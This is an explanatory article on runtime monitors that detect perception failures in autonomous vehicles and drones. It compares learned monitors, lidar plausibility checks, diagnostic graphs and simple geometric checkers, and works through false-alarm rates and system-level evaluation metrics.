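TRIM only predicts whether a frame contains a miss, but it also uses the preceding frames. It summarises the detector's internal values with a few statistics, such as their mean and maximum, and a small network processes the summaries of four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The AUROC is 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for a single frame. The small network takes only 0.16 milliseconds, but the false alarms are a serious problem:

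| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, TRIM flags 55% of all frames, and 6.7% of the remaining frames contain a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM alongside other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report better results for people in COCO photographs. Their monitor combines the internal state of a YOLOv8 detector with a description of the picture from DINO, a large pretrained network. It converts the two into lists of 64 numbers, a and b, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

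safety score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Training raises this score for pictures in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for pictures in which it missed someone. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject about 5% of the pictures without a miss. The detector found 84.5% of people in the accepted pictures, compared with 64.3% in all pictures. The percentage is higher because the monitor sets aside pictures in which the detector probably missed someone, not because the detector finds more people.

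Three out-of-distribution detectors left the figure at about 65%, so they were almost useless for these ordinary pictures. A monitor trained on the same labels but given only DINO's description as input reached 69.1%, so the monitored detector's internal state seems to matter a good deal. Running DINO as well as the detector takes extra time, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

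Both monitors learn from labels what counts as a miss. COCO's labels omit many small people, so if the detector and the annotators overlooked the same person, the picture counts as safe in the training data.

### Checking against time, other sensors and physics

Other checks need no examples of past failures. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes rules that developers write for a model's output, for example that a car in a video shouldn't disappear and reappear a moment later. Such a rule can reveal a gap in detection, but not an object that the detector never finds. A second camera can help catch such objects. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method in which software transfers each detected object to the other camera's view and flags a possible miss if the detector has no box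 there.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that compares detected objects with raw lidar measurements. The monitor divides the ground around the car into cells and marks as occupied those where the lidar has hit something above the road surface. An occupied cell that no detected object covers suggests that the detector missed something. If a detected object covers no occupied cells, it is probably a false positive.

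The same monitor checks whether each object moves in a physically possible way. If an object's reported speed jumps within a time δt, the acceleration check can detect a jump larger than about

a × δt + √2 × Δv

where a is the highest plausible acceleration and Δv is the uncertainty of each speed measurement. With a = 8 m/s², δt = 0.1 seconds and Δv = 1 m/s, the limit is 2.2 m/s. That is below the 3 m/s at which Buerkle and colleagues expect speed errors to become dangerous. A speed that is wrong by the same amount in every frame produces no jump, so the monitor has to notice that the object isn't where its speed would have taken it.

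The value of a plausibility check depends on how the car uses it. A pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars appears as suddenly as a false detection, so the check may flag the pedestrian as implausible. This does no harm if the car brakes for implausible objects, but if the car discards them, it may miss a real pedestrian.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but a single comparison can't show which. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine many comparisons in what they call a diagnostic graph:

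1. List the parts of the perception system and their outputs. In their experiments, these are detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and software that merges the three results.
2. List the ways each can fail. An output can have a missing or ghost obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong class.
3. Compare the outputs in pairs, within the area that both sensors cover. If one reports two obstacles and the other three, the test for missing or ghost obstacles fails. Three tests for each of the six pairs make 18 tests.
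4. Link each test to the failures that it checks for. These links form the graph.
5. Search for the set of failures that best explains the test results.

Suppose the lidar and radar each report an obstacle and the camera reports none. The two tests that involve the camera fail, and the test between the lidar and radar passes. One camera failure explains all three results, but blaming the lidar and radar requires two. The simplest version of the method picks the smallest set of failures that explains the results.

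A probabilistic version allows for unreliable tests. Let d be the probability that a test reacts to a faulty output, and a the probability that it reacts to a correct one. Then

P(test passes) = the product over both outputs of (1 − d) if the output is faulty, or (1 − a) if it is correct

If each sensor is faulty 2% of the time, d is 90% and a is 1%, the probability that only the camera is faulty is about 97%. Most of the remaining probability is that no sensor is faulty and both failed tests are false alarms. But if the camera and lidar both miss a real obstacle, the same reasoning would identify the radar as faulty, even though it is the only sensor that is right.

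Antonante and colleagues calculate that their graph is guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous failures if every test reacts whenever a failure it covers is present. The number drops to three if a test can fail to detect a failure that both outputs share, and to zero if a test can fail to detect any failure.

They then ran Baidu's Apollo driving software through ten simulated scenarios, including a hidden pedestrian and an overturned truck. The probabilistic version correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent, but a crude rule that always attributes the failure to the less trusted sensor was correct for 92.4%. Accuracy overstates performance here because most possible failures are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic version found 67% of the failures that occurred, and 85% of the failures it reported were real. Adding comparisons between successive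 moments raised the best method's precision on the sensors' outputs from about 90% to 97%.

If the car only has to detect that something is wrong, it can raise an alarm whenever any test fails. Without the comparisons over time, this rule was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic version, which sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a while, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and neither the camera nor the lidar detector reported it. In ten repeats with different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms, and its first warning came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. A deer is probably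 an unfamiliar object for Apollo's detectors, so this is better evidence about the value of a second sensor than about in-distribution errors.

### When two models make the same mistake

Comparing two models helps only if they rarely fail together. If two classifiers each get 2% of images wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of images

ImageNet networks fall far short of this because their predictions are similar. For example, Greedy Soups also failed on 45% of ViT-3B's 378 confirmed errors. Its confirmed error rate is about 1.4%, so it would have failed on only about five of them if the two models' errors were independent.

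With the same 45% overlap, the two classifiers in the example would both fail on 0.9% of images, 22 times as many as if their errors were independent. The correlation of 0.6 used earlier for two sensors gives a similar figure of 1.2%. A second network would then prevent roughly half of the first network's failures instead of 98%.

Comparing two networks can still expose an error when both are wrong, as long as their answers differ. But EVA-02 probably learned faulty labels, and two networks that learned the same ones would often give the same wrong answer.

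Adding more networks doesn't remove the overlap. All 66 of Guo's classifiers failed on the same 204 correctly labelled images. If their errors were independent, the chance of a single such image would be practically zero, even if each classifier got 30% of images wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest choosing networks trained in different ways, and cite work by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues on how training choices affect what a network learns. Newer measurements of the errors shared by the largest networks are hard to find. Even different kinds of sensor can fail together, as in the deer example. The lidar pulses probably hit the deer, but a trained network still had to recognise it.

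### What the car does after an alarm

In most research on monitors, an alarm is only a flag. Ferreira and colleagues review what a system could do next.

The mildest response is to substitute another estimate, from a backup sensor, a second model or a sharper image of the doubtful area. If a classifier can't distinguish between "car" and "truck", the system could fall back on "vehicle", which may be all the planner needs. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that the planner could assume the worst case for a doubtful measurement, for example that a car with an unknown speed is about to brake.

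Slowing down gains time without blocking the road. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 19 metres to 8.5. The car could also switch to a simpler control system that doesn't use the doubtful output, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a system is hard to design when the car needs machine learning to interpret its surroundings.

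The usual fallbacks are a human driver or an emergency stop. Handing control to the driver is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, as in Tempe, where the software alerted the operator too late.

An emergency stop can be dangerous on a motorway. If the car behind brakes equally hard but its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs a gap of at least

speed × 1.5 seconds

to avoid a collision. That is 21 metres at 50 km/h and 54 metres at 130 km/h. Many drivers follow more closely than that.

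Researchers disagree about whether unnecessary braking is a safety problem. Buerkle and colleagues treat ghost objects as a matter of comfort, while *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) warns that braking for them can cause rear-end collisions. The Zoox collisions linked to excessive braking support that warning. Trying to avoid false alarms can also reduce safety, as Uber's braking delay and the limits on Ford's cruise control show.

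### How many alarms are false

Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of those errors but also flags 10% of the correct outputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The error rate among accepted outputs falls from 2% to 0.45% (40 / 8,860). But only 14% of the alarms are real, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. If every alarm triggers the same reaction, the monitor is worth having only if an accepted error does more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary reaction (980 / 160 ≈ 6.1).

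As the model improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If the model made only 10 errors in 10,000 images, the same monitor would catch 8 of them and raise 999 false alarms, or about 125 for every error caught.

TRIM's results suggest that a false-alarm rate of 10% is optimistic for missed objects. At TRIM's rate of 50%, the monitor in the example would raise about 4,900 false alarms to catch the same 160 errors. The error rate among accepted outputs would also rise to 0.8%, because the monitor would discard so many correct ones.

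A car can reduce false alarms by responding only after several in a row. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about 10,800 flagged frames an hour. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring three in a row would cut this to about 100 alarms an hour and add a delay of less than a tenth of a second. But errors usually occur in runs of successive frames, and false alarms probably do too, so the real reduction would be smaller.

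### Measuring what a monitor does for the whole system

Counting flagged errors doesn't show whether the machine is safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score the consequences of each output for safety and for progress with the task, and define three measures:

safety gain = the average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

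residual hazard = the average of (safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor)

availability cost = the average of (progress without the monitor − progress with it)

The simplest scoring gives an accepted error a safety score of 0 and every other outcome a safety score of 1. It gives a rejected correct output a progress score of 0 and every other outcome a progress score of 1. For the monitor in the example, the safety gain is 160 / 10,000 = 0.016, the residual hazard is 0.004 and the availability cost is 0.098. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, which here is the 2% error rate.

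The researchers also tested two monitors, scoring them by what the machine did. The first ran in a driving simulator where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. It checked the image's contrast and whether detection boxes appeared implausibly suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The second was for a drone that had to choose an emergency landing site from a segmented image. This monitor re-examined each candidate site at full resolution and rejected those that seemed to include a road or building.

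| Test and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, errors caught in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, unsafe sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone, safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The car's monitor performed worse over whole runs than its single-frame results suggest. It removed about three quarters of the hazard and interfered in 6.5% of frames, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut availability by 80%. A run lasted 220 frames, and at a rate of 6.5% the first false alarm would come after about 15 frames on average if the alarms were independent. The test was harsher than ordinary driving, because Guerin and colleagues distorted the images with effects such as smoke and sun glare. A car that slowed down after an alarm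 and then carried on would also lose much less time.

For the drone, false alarms are themselves dangerous, because if the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. In the final choice of site, the monitor removed only a third of the hazard (0.108 / 0.320), although it had rejected 80% of the unsafe candidate sites.

### Can the monitor be trusted more than the model?

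A neural-network monitor can fail for the same reasons as the network it checks. It is also harder to test than that network, because its miss rate can be measured only on images the network gets wrong. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one error in 1,000 requires testing it on 3,000 errors and having it catch them all. A network with a 2% error rate makes about that many errors in 150,000 labelled images.

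One answer is to make the monitor simple enough for engineers to work out its limits. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks a car's neural detector with an untrained geometric algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles. The algorithm doesn't classify an obstacle as, say, a deer, because a car that stays off all occupied ground will avoid the obstacle whatever it is.

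The researchers analyse which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find under stated conditions. In a simplified version, it finds every obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ a × x + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. With illustrative values of a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, it would find anything at least half a metre tall within 40 metres. By the stopping-distance formula, the car could then drive at up to 78 km/h and still stop in time. Nobody can derive such a limit for a neural detector. The algorithm is also fast, at 40 milliseconds per lidar scan on a single core of an embedded processor.

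Ferreira and colleagues object that a car that stopped for everything its lidar detected would be too cautious, since it should brake hard for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. Bansal and colleagues limit this problem by using their check only for obstacles that the main detector has missed and the car could hit. Simplicity also limits which errors a monitor can catch, so one that uses only lidar geometry can't detect that a classifier has mistaken a red light for a green one.

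The other answer is to have a separate team build the monitor with different sensors and methods, so that it is less likely to share the model's weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing system that combined four different monitors and prevented every runway exit that the neural network would have caused in the test set. But they are cautious about the field as a whole. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several monitors did poorly despite good results in their original papers.

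Evaluations of monitors in vehicles on public roads are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The results above come from photographs, recorded drives and simulators. To measure how many errors a car's monitor misses, a company would have to record sensor data, including when there was no alarm, and have people label it afterwards, because the correct labels aren't available while the car is driving.
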